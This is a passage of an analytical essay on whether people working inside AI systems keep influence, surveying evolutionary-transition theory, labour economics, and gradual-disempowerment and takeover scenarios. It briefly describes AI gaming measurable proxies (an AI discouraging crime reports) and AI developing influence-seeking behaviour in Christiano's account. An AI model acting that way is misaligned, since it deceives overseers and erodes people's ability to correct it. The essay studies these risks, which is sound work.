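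The philosopher Nick Bostrom applies the idea to minds in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagines uploads, much like Hanson's ems, in an economy where anyone can buy a module specialised for a particular mental task. An upload that does its own arithmetic loses business to one that buys a better arithmetic module. The same can happen to language, planning and every other faculty. The result might be a productive society of specialised programs in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom also fears that competitors who spend all their resources on growth will outgrow people who spend some on things they enjoy.

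Bostrom offers this as a possibility rather than a prediction, and nobody knows whether a network of specialists would outperform a unified mind. His mechanism does show that a company could replace the connected worker gradually. It could buy a module for judging colours one year and another for spotting irritated customers the next. Each purchase might make sense by itself, and eventually her remaining tasks would not justify the cost of the implant.

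### How long the decline would take

A simple calculation shows how fast competition of this kind could work. Call companies that include human workers hybrids, and let x be their share of a market's output. The odds are the hybrids' share divided by everyone else's, or x ÷ (1 − x). If hybrids grow more slowly than machine-only companies by s a year, the natural logarithm of the odds falls by s every year:

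ln(x ÷ (1 − x)) = ln(x₀ ÷ (1 − x₀)) − s × t

Here x₀ is the starting share and t is the number of years. If hybrids start with 99 per cent of the market, the odds are 99 to 1, and the logarithm of 99 is about 4.6. At a 50 per cent share the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so hybrids fall to that share after 4.6 ÷ s years.

| Growth gap | From 99% to 90% | From 99% to 50% | From 99% to 1% |
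|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 240 years | 460 years | 919 years |
| 5% a year | 48 years | 92 years | 184 years |
| 20% a year | 12 years | 23 years | 46 years |
| 50% a year | 5 years | 9 years | 18 years |

In every row, the fall in hybrids' market share from 99 to 90 per cent takes more than half of the time needed to fall from 99 to 50 per cent. At a gap of 5 per cent, an observer who looked only at market share would see little change for decades, even though competitive conditions stayed the same throughout.

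The gap in growth depends on a worker's net cost relative to what the company owns. In the earlier example, the worker who checks the machine's decisions cost the company $175 a shift more than she contributed once the machine was right 90 per cent of the time, or $43,750 over a year of 250 shifts. If the company reinvests all its profits and owns $1 million of equipment per worker, it grows about 4.4 percentage points a year more slowly than a rival without people, and hybrids like it fall to half the market in 105 years. With $100,000 of equipment per worker, the gap is 44 points and the fall takes about ten years.

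A company with $100 million of equipment per worker would lose so little by keeping its workers that the same fall would take more than 10,000 years. Competition puts little pressure on companies to remove such a small expense, so a few people could remain inside very large machine systems. Delay weakens this argument somewhat, because a larger system would have more equipment standing idle while it waited for a person's answer.

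The calculation assumes that the gap stays constant, that both kinds of company serve the same customers, and that no hybrid changes its methods. The last assumption is the least realistic. A manager who sees a rival saving money can dismiss the human workers next month, and hybrids would then disappear much faster than the table shows. Customers who prefer human work would slow the decline, as would rules that protect hybrids from competition.

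Hybrids could also grow faster than their rivals at first and still lose nearly the whole market within a working lifetime. Suppose they start with 99 per cent of the market and grow 5 percentage points a year faster than their rivals, but improving machines shift that gap against them by one point every year. Their share rises slightly for five years and returns to 99 per cent after ten, then falls to 50 per cent after 36 years and to 1 per cent after 48.

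Hybrid companies can lose market share while their output grows. If machine-only companies grow by 10 per cent a year and hybrids by 5, the hybrids will be producing roughly a hundred times their original output when they fall to half the market. The connected worker might not notice the change unless her employer and its rivals needed the same scarce land, energy or chips. Faster-growing rivals could then outbid her employer for them, and hybrids' output would begin to fall.

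### How separate organisms become one

So far, each company can add or drop people as it likes. If humans and AI could reproduce only together, a variant that dropped its human part would leave no descendants. Something similar has happened several times in the history of life, when entities that once reproduced separately became parts of one new reproducing unit. This is called an evolutionary transition in individuality. Single cells became animals and plants this way, and some insects came to live in colonies that reproduce as a unit.

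Biologists call an evolutionary transition fraternal when the parts are related, like the cells of one body, and egalitarian when they come from different lineages, as when two kinds of microbe merged to form the ancestor of complex cells. Despite the name, the partners in an egalitarian transition don't necessarily end up equal.

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey applies this theory to people in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023). He considers a fraternal transition among humans very unlikely because a society doesn't produce daughter societies that resemble it, the way a beehive produces daughter hives. Societies differ and can displace one another, but he compares this to grey squirrels replacing red ones in parts of Britain. He thinks a transition that joins humans with AI could happen soon.

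Rainey uses ecological scaffolding to explain how a new unit could start to reproduce before evolution has given it the means. The surroundings impose the necessary pattern. His example is a pond with reeds spaced well apart. Bacteria form a mat around each reed because oxygen is plentiful at the surface. When one mat grows heavy and sinks, cells from another drift over and colonise the vacant reed. The new mat resembles its source, so mats now have parents and offspring, although the bacteria cannot form a body. Mats whose cells hold them up for longer get more chances to colonise other reeds.

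Rainey's colleagues tested the idea with two strains of a bacterium that differed only in colour. They put equal numbers of red and green cells in each of 60 small wells, where an even mixture looks yellow. Every 48 hours they kept 30 communities and discarded the rest. They then took two samples of about 100 cells from each remaining community to start new wells.

Green cells grow faster than red ones. When the experimenters chose the 30 communities at random, green had taken over after 35 rounds. When they chose the yellowest communities, the mixture survived, because a community that lost its red cells had no offspring. This result is the best evidence here against the claim that competition always removes the weaker part.

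However, the experimenters supplied the rule and enforced it every two days. Without it, the red cells disappeared, much as Hendrycks would predict. Rainey expects communities under such a rule to eventually evolve interactions between the partners that keep the mixture stable. Computer models support this, and in them the offspring still resemble their parents after the rule is removed. The red and green cell experiment did not run long enough to show this.

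### Inheriting an AI

For humans, Rainey proposes that society could supply the scaffold. The law could require everybody to carry a personal AI device, and require parents to have the contents of theirs copied to a new device for each child. The algorithms on a parent's device would have adapted to that parent over years of use. Children would then inherit their parents' AI as well as their genes. If some combinations of person and AI had more children than others, natural selection would act on the combinations.

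The AI needs only a reliable rule of transmission, not a place in human DNA. Rainey points out that families already do something similar when a child receives a parent's old phone with its apps and subscriptions. At first the AI depends completely on its human, while the human could manage without the AI. He expects selection on the pair to eventually leave neither able to manage alone.

Rainey considers whether one parent or both should pass on the AI. Mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, come from one parent in most animals. If both parents passed them on, different mitochondria could compete inside the child and damage it. He concludes that AI from a single parent would probably work best. He also worries that a state or religious movement could serve its own goals by altering what parents pass on to their children.

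The proposal would take a long time to work if it relied on births alone. The experiment with bacteria ran for 35 rounds of two days each. At 30 years a generation, 35 human generations would take more than a thousand years. In the calculation above, a growth gap of 5 per cent reduced hybrid companies to 1 per cent of a market in 184 years, or about six generations.

Rainey anticipates part of this objection when he compares AI to a hammer. People and hammers have also shaped each other, but an AI learns from its user and responds at once, so he expects dependence to grow much faster than it did with earlier tools. It is plausible that people will come to depend on AI this quickly, but that does not make AI depend on people for any longer, and only AI's dependence on people protects the human part from competition.

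### Three routes and what each produces

Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg continued the argument in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025). Rainey summarises their framework in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026). In this framework, powerful AI systems could act as a scaffold by changing the conditions under which people live and have children, even if the systems never reproduced.

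The word "autogenic" in the 2026 title refers to partners that a lineage produces itself, as humans produced AI. Rainey uses transmissible cancers to show that a by-product of an organism can become a separate competitor. For example, a facial cancer in Tasmanian devils began as the cells of one animal and now passes between devils as an independent lineage. In other circumstances, a by-product can become part of how the organism reproduces. He describes three routes for humans and AI.

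| | Persistent AI | Replicating AI | AI inherited through upbringing |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the AI continues | Developers retrain and update it | AI systems leave varied copies of themselves | Each child receives a version of a parent's AI |
| How it joins with people | It shapes the conditions of their lives | Separate lineages come to rely on each other | It becomes part of a child's development |
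| Can the pair have offspring? | No | Yes, if the partners become reliably coupled | Yes |

Today's large language models fit the description of persistent AI because each is one continuing system that improves through retraining and keeps its gains. Suppose two families use the same model and one has more children. The families' descendants differ in their genes but still share the model, so there is no better human-AI pair for selection to favour. If each family had its own AI and passed on a copy, a successful pair would leave more pairs like itself. So only replicating or inherited AI can produce a new reproducing unit.

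Rainey mentions a borderline case, in which institutions let people have children only together with a particular AI system. Human reproduction would then depend on the AI, but the AI would persist without producing a successor for each child, so the composite of human and AI would still have no offspring of its own.

A worker connected to an AI system is a long way from forming a lineage with it. Her children inherit neither her job nor a copy of the machine, and the company can replace her with a stranger. If the company instead gave her daughter a system derived from the one her mother had worked with, and the daughter passed hers on in turn, the family and its machines would start to form a lineage, but this could not happen within one worker's career.

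### Whether companies and AI models reproduce

Companies vary and compete, but Rainey notes that they do not ordinarily reproduce. A successful company usually grows or buys a rival, and a new company founded by its former staff may have little in common with it. He thinks AI could change this. If a portable AI system stored a company's routines, knowledge, training methods and ways of making decisions, somebody could copy the system to a new place, where it would recruit new people and form a daughter company that closely resembled its parent.

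Suppose the connected worker's company opens a second site in this way. The copied system includes the task queue, the rules for checking answers and the model of a good worker, and hires a thousand people locally. Rainey expects such organisations to select, train and keep people who comply with the AI's routines. A worker who often questions the system may be valuable to customers, but she makes the second site less like the first.

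Reproduction of this kind preserves the organisation, but the new site's success doesn't depend on whether the first site's workers have children, because it can recruit from the general population. If a third site can operate without recruiting anyone, it can still copy itself. Companies that reproduced would therefore inherit their methods more faithfully, but they would be just as free to drop their workers.

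AI models already satisfy some of the conditions. They vary, and developers reuse the designs, data and training methods that worked. Users of openly available models often modify one and publish the result, so the new model has a recognisable parent. But for the models that AI companies run themselves, the developers decide which versions to extend and which to retire, which is more like breeding livestock than life in the wild. Whether a model has descendants also doesn't depend on whether a particular human has children.

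Hendrycks would count all of this as enough for natural selection, since he requires only that later versions resemble earlier ones. Rainey sets a higher standard for a new individual, since the pair of human and AI must itself have offspring. The two views are compatible, and together they favour the pessimists. Competition can already remove human workers, because companies copy what succeeds, but it can't protect them as part of a joint individual until humans and AI start to reproduce together.

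*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) points out that joint evolution does not guarantee a stable higher-level individual. Past transitions also needed ways of aligning the parts' interests and suppressing conflict between them. An animal's body, for example, has to restrain cells that keep dividing when they should stop, because they can cause cancer.

Conflict between humans and today's AI would be hard to suppress because they have so few shared stakes. Solé and his co-authors define agency by how much a system's own choices matter to its continued existence. A person who makes enough bad choices dies, but engineers can copy or pause an AI, or restart it after a failure, usually with no loss to the system. If the connected worker and her machine make a disastrous decision together, she may lose her livelihood while the company restores the machine from the previous day's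 backup.

### What happened to the mitochondrion

The mitochondrion is the most successful example of a partner that another cell took in. More than a billion years ago, a bacterium began to live inside another microbe, an archaeon, and their descendants include every animal, plant and fungus. The bacterium became the mitochondrion, and the archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which holds most of the cell's genes and regulates its activity.

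The bacterium that became the mitochondrion lost most of its genome. Its free-living relatives typically have thousands of genes, while the mitochondria in human cells have 37. Only 13 of these contain instructions for proteins, although a mitochondrion needs more than a thousand kinds. Over time, copies of many bacterial genes moved into the nucleus. Once the cell could make a protein from the nuclear copy and deliver it, the mitochondrion no longer needed its own copy and could lose it, just as the molecules in Spiegelman's tube lost what their surroundings supplied.

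A mitochondrion still divides, but the cell controls the process, and the mitochondrion cannot live by itself. The ancient bacterium it descends from did extraordinarily well in survival and numbers, but it did so by ceasing to be an organism.

Rainey warns that humans could end up in the same position. Selection on a composite of humans and AI would favour whichever part best coordinated the whole, so humans would not get the role of the nucleus just because they invented AI. People might remain essential as suppliers of energy, labour or some kind of judgement while the AI controlled information, development and reproduction.

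The connected worker could begin transferring her skills to the system through ordinary training data. Each time the system learns a skill from her recorded answers, she has less reason to practise it. After ten years she may do excellent work while linked but have few skills that another employer wants. She is still free to unplug every evening, and the company still benefits from having her, but as the system takes over more of what she once did for herself, she can do less without it in the other sixteen hours of the day.

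When this kind of integration lasts, competition keeps the human part but absorbs it into the system, so it is no longer a separate agent that could leave or bargain. The original arrangement would therefore end under either argument, whether hybrids lose or last.

Even mitochondria can be lost. In 2016 Anna Karnkowska and her colleagues reported that a microbe from the gut of a chinchilla had none, although its ancestors did. It lives where there is little oxygen and gets its energy in another way. Its ancestors had also acquired bacterial genes that took over another essential job from the mitochondria. Once the microbe's lineage had substitutes for everything its mitochondria did, it could lose them, even after more than a billion years of partnership.

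Some partnerships last without either partner absorbing the other. Figs and the wasps that pollinate them, which were Licklider's model for how people could work with computers, have relied on each other for tens of millions of years and still reproduce separately. Hendrycks cites reef-building corals and the algae that live inside them. The coral gives the algae shelter and raw materials, and receives up to 90 per cent of the organic matter they make by photosynthesis.

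AI companies can deliberately look for substitutes for human labour, and they have a financial reason to do so wherever that labour is expensive. Figs and corals cannot set out to replace the wasps and algae they depend on. A human-AI partnership could resemble the one between fig and wasp only while people supplied something that remained hard to replace despite the companies' efforts.

People could also keep control as the partnership became closer. Solé and his co-authors distinguish tightly integrated pairs in which the human can still monitor and correct the combined system from those in which this control has weakened. Close integration can help when control is strong, because corrections take effect quickly, but when control is weak, the same speed amplifies errors and dependence. They mention social isolation and excessive attachment to a chatbot as possible causes of weakened control,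 and stress that intelligent people can lose control this way too.

### Testing for a parasite

Whether integration counts as mutualism or parasitism depends on who gains from it. Hu-Bolz and Stovold (2025), in *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?*, try to answer that question with a simulated game between a user, an AI and the user's environment. The user can learn from the environment directly, which takes effort, or ask the AI, which is easy but less reliable. The AI learns about the environment only through the user.

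One worry is a vicious circle. The more someone asks the machine, the worse she becomes at finding things out for herself, so she asks it more often. Meanwhile, the machine learns more about her and gives answers she finds more convincing. Eventually she can no longer work without the machine, which benefits from her information.

In the simulation, each of the three players is in one of two states. The user knows a lot or a little about the task, the AI is strong or weak, and the environment is complex or simple. Numerical weights determine how strongly each state affects the others in the next round. The user gradually learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest reward. Hu-Bolz and Stovold ran each version 50 times and averaged the results.

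They measured the relationship between the user and the machine with two quantities from information theory. Mutual information measures how much knowing the user's state helps to predict the machine's at the same moment, and vice versa. Transfer entropy measures how much the past of one helps to predict the future of the other, beyond what the other's own past reveals. Unlike mutual information, transfer entropy has a direction, so it can show which is influencing the other.

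When the machine strongly influenced the user but changed slowly itself, mutual information between them stayed high, and the system as a whole became more predictable. Hu-Bolz and Stovold interpret this as the user and machine acting as a cohesive unit. Their test of individuality is whether a system carries information from its past into its future, so a pair that has no offspring could pass it but fail Rainey's.

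With other weights, influence flowed almost entirely from the user to the machine. The machine tracked the user only until it had learned to predict her, then settled into its own routine. Its uncertainty fell while hers stayed high, and she learned hardly anything from it. Hu-Bolz and Stovold call this parasitic behaviour.

The result is weaker than the name suggests. Hu-Bolz and Stovold set the weight for the machine's influence on the user close to zero, so she unsurprisingly learned little from it. This setup also differs from the vicious circle, in which the user relies on the machine more and more. A biologist would look for harm before calling a partner a parasite, and learning little is not in itself harm. They acknowledge that they have not yet calibrated the model with real-world data, and they plan to do so through user studies.

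A company could look for harm more directly by testing the connected worker's judgement without the link when she starts the job and again every year, and comparing her with similar people who do other work. If her unaided score fell while the machine improved from her answers, the arrangement would be harming her unless her pay made up for the loss. The study of Polish colonoscopy clinics measured how doctors performed without their AI, but it did not examine whether the AI had gained anything from them.

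## Whether being needed gives people influence

People could work inside AI systems for a long time, paid and with time off, and still have no say in what those systems do. A worker might expect a company that needs her to take some notice of what she wants. The best-known argument about how people could lose influence to AI partly supports this expectation, since its central claim is that institutions serve people largely because they depend on them.

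Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the argument in six steps:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments mostly produce what people want, though nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need their labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of control weaken.
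4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can spread.
6. If they all drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may never regain the ability.

People could lose influence without any AI rebelling or deceiving anybody. The argument for this depends most on the claim that institutions serve people because they need people. That claim is hard to test because, as Kulveit and his co-authors point out, nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could do without people.

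### Economy, culture and state

In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, and workers' pay for about 60 per cent of national income. People therefore do most of the work of production and buy most of what is produced. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want her money, and she has money because somebody wants her work. If AI does the work, money no longer goes mainly to workers, and companies produce for whoever has the money instead. Strikes also lose their force when employers can replace strikers with machines.

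Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment, relative and absolute. In the relative case, people may be richer than today, but their share of spending and decisions keeps shrinking. In the absolute case, they struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The decline can begin before AI can do people's jobs. If everyone expects AI to take over an occupation in ten years, employers and students have less reason to invest in training for it now.

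The paper applies evolutionary theory to culture, treating ideas, customs and stories as variants that spread from person to person. Some help the people who adopt them, as a good recipe does, while others exploit those people's weaknesses. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to run out of them, which limits the damage. That limit would disappear if AI systems could create such ideas and pass them on among themselves.

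The paper's early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People posted their conversations with it online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The example shows less than the theory claims, because Sydney spread through people who found it fascinating.

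Governments have needed people to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices, which gave rulers a reason to educate them and grant them rights. Officials and soldiers can also refuse an order. AI could replace people in all of these roles. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to decide which laws to pass and how to interpret existing ones. Citizens would find it harder to protest against a government that could predict and prevent unrest.

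Kulveit and his co-authors argue that relying on a healthy institution to correct a failing one, as when a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, shifts the burden onto the state. A government funded by taxes on wages loses money when its people are too ill to work, whereas one that taxes AI companies to pay its people an income saves money whenever it cuts the payments. The companies can also spend some of their profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

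*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted technical progress. If progress stalled while people were still essential to a tenth of all work, the people doing that work might keep some influence, though how much would depend on more than being needed.

### What a needed worker can bargain with

A company may need connected workers as a group without needing any particular one. Suppose it employs 1,000 of them, and each brings in $300 a day more than her wage. If one quits and the company takes two days to replace her, it loses $600. If all of them quit and it can bring in only 50 replacements a day, it takes 20 days to replace them all and loses $3.15 million, or $3,150 for each worker. Each worker therefore has about five times as much bargaining power when they all act together.

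Workers can use this power only if they can afford to go without pay for longer than the 20 days. They also have to organise, and because the company runs the system they work through, it might notice a coordinated slowdown before it became a strike.

A successful strike may win workers higher pay without giving them any control over what the company does with their labour. A soldier ordered to fire on a crowd knows what he is being told to do, but a worker whose brain is connected to an AI system may have no idea what her neural activity is computing, so she cannot refuse one use and accept another. She has only slightly more control if the system uses her judgement instead, because it can divide a task into harmless-looking questions. When asked whether two photographs show the same face, she can't tell whether her answer will help to find a lost child or a dissident.

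A person who works as part of an AI system may even help to reduce other people's influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI agents alone. If a team's work reflects human values poorly but beats unaided human work on cost or quality, it will spread anyway. Important decisions could then drift away from what people want, even though a person took part in each one.

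### Scarce labour in western and eastern Europe

European peasants became harder to replace after the Black Death, the plague that reached the continent in 1347. Europe's population fell by about two-thirds between 1348 and 1420, according to a high estimate in Rogowski's *Exogenous Loss of Labor* (2023). The amount of land stayed the same, so each remaining worker was worth more to a landowner.

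After the Black Death, wages rose in most of western Europe, and serfdom, which bound peasants to a lord's land and obliged them to work for him, came to an end. Landowners switched from crops to grazing, which needs fewer workers. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2020) caution in *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* that the rise in wages lasted only in some parts of Europe. East of the river Elbe, serfdom grew harsher over the following centuries, until many peasants could not change where they lived or worked.

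The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that scarce labour causes serfdom, because landowners who would have to pay free workers high wages gain more by using force. As *Contagious Coercion* (2023) recounts, the historian Robert Brenner objected in 1976 that western Europe had lost a comparable share of its people, but coercion had declined there.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, explain how both outcomes are possible. In their model, an employer offers a worker a contract and at the same time decides how much to spend on means of coercion. They call these "guns", but the term also covers guards, confiscated identity papers and friendly courts. If she refuses the contract, she gets her outside option ū, which is the value of the best life she could have elsewhere, minus the harm g that he can do to her as she leaves:

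value of refusing = ū − g

If she accepts, she chooses how hard to work, and her effort a is the probability that the work succeeds. The employer pays her only if it does. Each extra unit of threat makes refusing worse, so he can cut this payment by one unit, but he saves that unit only when the work succeeds. One more unit of threat therefore saves him an average of 0.5 units if the work succeeds half the time, and 0.8 if it succeeds 80 per cent of the time.

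An employer who wants more effort has more to gain from coercion. Employers want more effort when the output is more valuable, so a coerced worker is worse off with a more productive employer. A worker with good alternatives is expensive to employ, so her employer asks for less effort and coerces her less.

Scarce labour raises the price of what workers produce, which encourages coercion, but it also improves their alternatives, which discourages it. What matters is whether the gap between the two widens or narrows. These invented numbers show both cases:

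| | Before the plague | West, after | East, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a successful harvest | 20 | 22 | 25 |
| Value of the worker's outside option | 10 | 15 | 11 |
| Gap | 10 | 7 | 14 |
| Coercion | | Falls | Rises |

Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that western peasants gained more from scarcity because they had better alternatives, particularly in towns. Eastern towns were fewer and weaker, and western demand for eastern farm goods kept prices high. Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards (2021) found support for Domar in records of Bohemian serf villages from 1757, where more land per worker led on balance to more coercion. Politics probably mattered too, because landowners all over Europe wanted laws that tied workers to the land, and rulers decided whether to grant them.

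The model also shows why a right to quit may be worth little. Let γ be the chance that a worker who leaves ends up with another coercive employer, and let G be the average level of coercion. Her outside option is then:

ū = ũ − G × γ ÷ (1 − γ)

Here ũ is what she could get in a job without coercion. Her outside option falls by G if γ is one half, and by three times G if γ is three quarters. So the connected worker gains little from being able to leave her company if most of the others that would hire her treat people the same way.

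Being hard to replace can be dangerous for a coerced worker. In a free labour market, a worker with a rare skill can ask for more money. But in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model of coerced labour, a skill that is useful only to a worker's present employer raises what he gains from her effort without improving her alternatives, so he coerces her more. She does better to learn skills she could use elsewhere.

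No one threatens the connected worker with violence to make her stay, but a debt for her surgery, or an implant that only the company could maintain, would still make it harder for her to leave. The more she adapted to one company's system, the more that company would gain from keeping her this way.

### States that live on oil

The plague made landowners need each worker more, whereas oil revenue can make a government need its people less, because it depends less on taxing them. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that AI will have the same effect as oil on a larger scale. In its account, states and companies invest in people because people bring in taxes or profits and because they can threaten those in power. Oil weakens the first reason, but AI could weaken both, because it could also replace soldiers and officials. Unlike oil, it would not run out.

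Some of their evidence is weak. They cite the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has more than $24 trillion worth of minerals, though 73.5 per cent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But those minerals are still in the ground and bring the government no revenue, and the World Bank, in the passage they quote, blames war, political upheaval and authoritarian rule.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a better comparison, which Drago and Laine take from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had resource revenue of a little over $8,000 a person between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocrat in power for decades. From 1971 to 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Oil revenue alone did not determine how the two governments treated their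 people.

Scholars disagree about whether rulers would spend such revenue on generous welfare to win their people's loyalty or keep it for a small elite. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend more on welfare when they have reason to fear a revolt. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler who gives in to a threat can return to repression later, and that AI surveillance and cheap armed drones would make revolts less threatening.

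Norway is the best counterexample. Its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen, and its government is among the most democratic in the world. Drago and Laine attribute this to the strong democracy and capable civil service Norway had before it found oil. They cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. If AI works the same way, institutions built while people are still needed could keep protecting them afterwards.

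Neither side can prove its case from oil states. Bad government may cause dependence on oil, rather than result from it, by preventing other industries from developing. Norway gets only about 30 per cent of its state revenue from oil, so it still depends heavily on its people. Every oil state still needs people in its army, its ministries and its oilfields.

The connected worker's position is closer to an oil worker's than to an ordinary citizen's. In late 1978, striking oil workers in Iran cut off most of the Shah's export revenue, and his government fell within months. The strikers were a small part of the population, but they were hard to replace and acted together.

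| | Needed as a group? | Hard to replace individually? | Able to stop work? | Able to direct its use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western labourers after the plague | Yes | Yes | Often, by moving away | Only on their own land |
| Eastern serfs | Yes | Yes | Rarely, and at great risk | No |
| Iranian oil workers in 1978 | Yes | Yes | Yes, together | No |
| Connected worker | Yes, while she adds more than she costs | Not if others are waiting | Yes, if she can afford to | No |

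The eastern serfs and the Iranian oil workers have the same answers in the first two columns but differ in whether they could stop work. The connected worker would be in a stronger position if her company had no queue of applicants and she had enough savings to strike. But neither change would let her decide what the system does with her work.

### Measurable goals and production webs

Two earlier accounts, which Kulveit and colleagues summarise, reach similar conclusions with different arguments. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure, which is dangerous when that differs from what they want. If a city rewards an AI for reducing reported crime, for example, the AI may discourage people from reporting it. In his account, life gets worse as society hands more decisions to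 such systems, even though the figures improve.

Christiano also worried that training could produce AI systems with patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence. These patterns could come to dominate a system and cause it to break down suddenly. His scenario depends on flaws in what individual AIs learn to pursue, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how people as a whole could lose influence even if every AI did what its owner asked.

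In a 2023 paper, the AI researcher Andrew Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a "production web" of automated companies that prefer to deal with other automated companies because they are faster. If an order passes through ten companies that each take one second, it takes ten seconds. If one of them waits a minute for a person, the order takes 69 seconds, so the other nine have a reason to avoid that company even if its work is excellent and cheap.

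Once the companies in such a web supply only one another, they have no workers or customers whose welfare affects their profits. Critch expects humanity to then die out through pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict. In 2024 he estimated a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually hand over control in this way and die out, on top of the risk from other causes, and he put most of that chance between 2030 and 2040. These figures are personal estimates, far more specific than the evidence supports.

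Critch's account is the most threatening of the three to the connected worker's job, because her company could lose its trading partners over the one-minute wait for her answer. In Christiano's account, she could keep her job and spend years giving accurate answers to a system that pursued the wrong goal, and neither her accuracy nor the company's figures would reveal the problem.

### Warnings, votes and cheap goods

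*Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists the objection that if humanity avoids the other risks from AI, advanced systems may help it deal with this one. Many people would similarly expect capable and honest AI advisers to warn them before any of this happened, but a warning may not be enough. Suppose each of ten companies gains $10 million by replacing its human managers with AI, and each replacement costs each of the ten companies $2 million by weakening the public institutions they rely on.

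If all ten companies replace their managers, each gains $10 million but loses $20 million, a net loss of $10 million. Yet whatever the others do, each company is $8 million better off replacing its own managers than keeping them. An honest adviser would have to tell its client both facts, and the client might well replace its managers anyway. 80,000 Hours describes a board that overrules its AI's strategy, after which the company's share price falls.

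The objection is stronger if the advisers can negotiate with one another. An enforceable agreement would save each company $10 million, and AI could make one easier to draft and monitor. Kulveit and his co-authors themselves propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests. Somebody would still have to enforce the agreement against companies that would gain by breaking it.

Another objection is that people will still own property after they lose their jobs. Kulveit and his co-authors cite the writer Beren Millidge, who replies that England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs. A person can grow richer while her share of total wealth shrinks. If her savings grow by 5 per cent a year while total wealth grows by 20 per cent, after 20 years she is 2.65 times as rich, but her share has fallen by 93 per cent.

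She would do better to invest in the whole economy, so that her savings also earned 20 per cent. But if she spent a quarter of that return each year while total wealth kept growing by 20 per cent, her share of it would fall by more than half in 20 years. Property could therefore keep people comfortable for a long time, as long as governments kept enforcing their rights to it, but it would preserve their influence less well.

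People keep their votes when their work is no longer needed. Pensioners have considerable influence in many democracies because they vote, which is evidence against the claim that governments serve only the people they need. The evidence is limited, because most working people expect to be pensioners one day and so have their own reason to support them, and because human officials still count the votes and carry out the results.

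*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how people could keep the right to vote while their votes stop affecting government decisions. In this scenario, constant outrage makes public debate look inefficient, so governments delegate more decisions to AI, and people then lose the skills they would need to challenge those decisions. The scenario is speculative, and a society could interrupt it at several points, for example by requiring officials to make certain decisions without AI.

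Competition among AI companies should also benefit consumers. If ten companies offer medical advice, each has a reason to make its advice better and cheaper. This works for people who have money to spend. But it does not prevent companies from competing to make a product more addictive, and it gives people no influence over the growing part of the economy in which they buy nothing. Competition could make people prosperous without giving them power, which is what Kulveit and his co-authors mean by relative disempowerment.

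People with no influence over a society run by AI could not correct the system if it stopped being benevolent, so they would depend on its goodwill lasting forever. Some people might still accept having no influence, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that a society run by benevolent AI could look like a utopia.

### Measuring influence

Kulveit and his co-authors suggest tracking the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, the proportion of popular media that people create, and AI's share of national income, counted separately from the shares of labour and capital. They also suggest measuring how complicated laws are, since people can't easily influence laws they don't understand. Such figures would show how much work AI does, but not whether the people still involved have any effect.

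*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a chain in which AI with general abilities displaces human labour, people can no longer afford to live, and they lose their autonomy. Because this chain starts with job loss, it does not cover workers who lose influence while still employed.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rates human agency from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). It estimates the probability of permanently losing influence separately, because people with little influence now may regain it. Medieval peasants in western Europe would have scored low in 1340, but many of their descendants gained their freedom. The scale doesn't measure how influence is divided among people, so a society in which one company's owners decided everything might still score high.

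*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) formally models one person and an AI adviser. Its index of disempowerment is what the person could have achieved without the adviser minus what she can expect to achieve with it, both judged by the goals she started with. If she could have reached 60 points alone and can expect 50 with the adviser, the index is 10. If good advice raises her expected score to 80, the index is −20, so relying on AI does not in itself count as disempowerment.

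Under the model's assumptions, as the adviser gains influence over the person it advises, she can achieve less by ignoring it, even if her goals stay the same. The model leaves out the possibility that the adviser changes her goals.

According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three ways in which AI could disempower people. It could exercise power over them, weaken their ability to get what they want, or take over the main role in deciding humanity's future. The connected worker already experiences the first during her shift, when the system sets her tasks and pace. The advice model's index would reflect the second if the link left her less able to manage alone. The third could happen even if she remained healthy, skilled and well paid.

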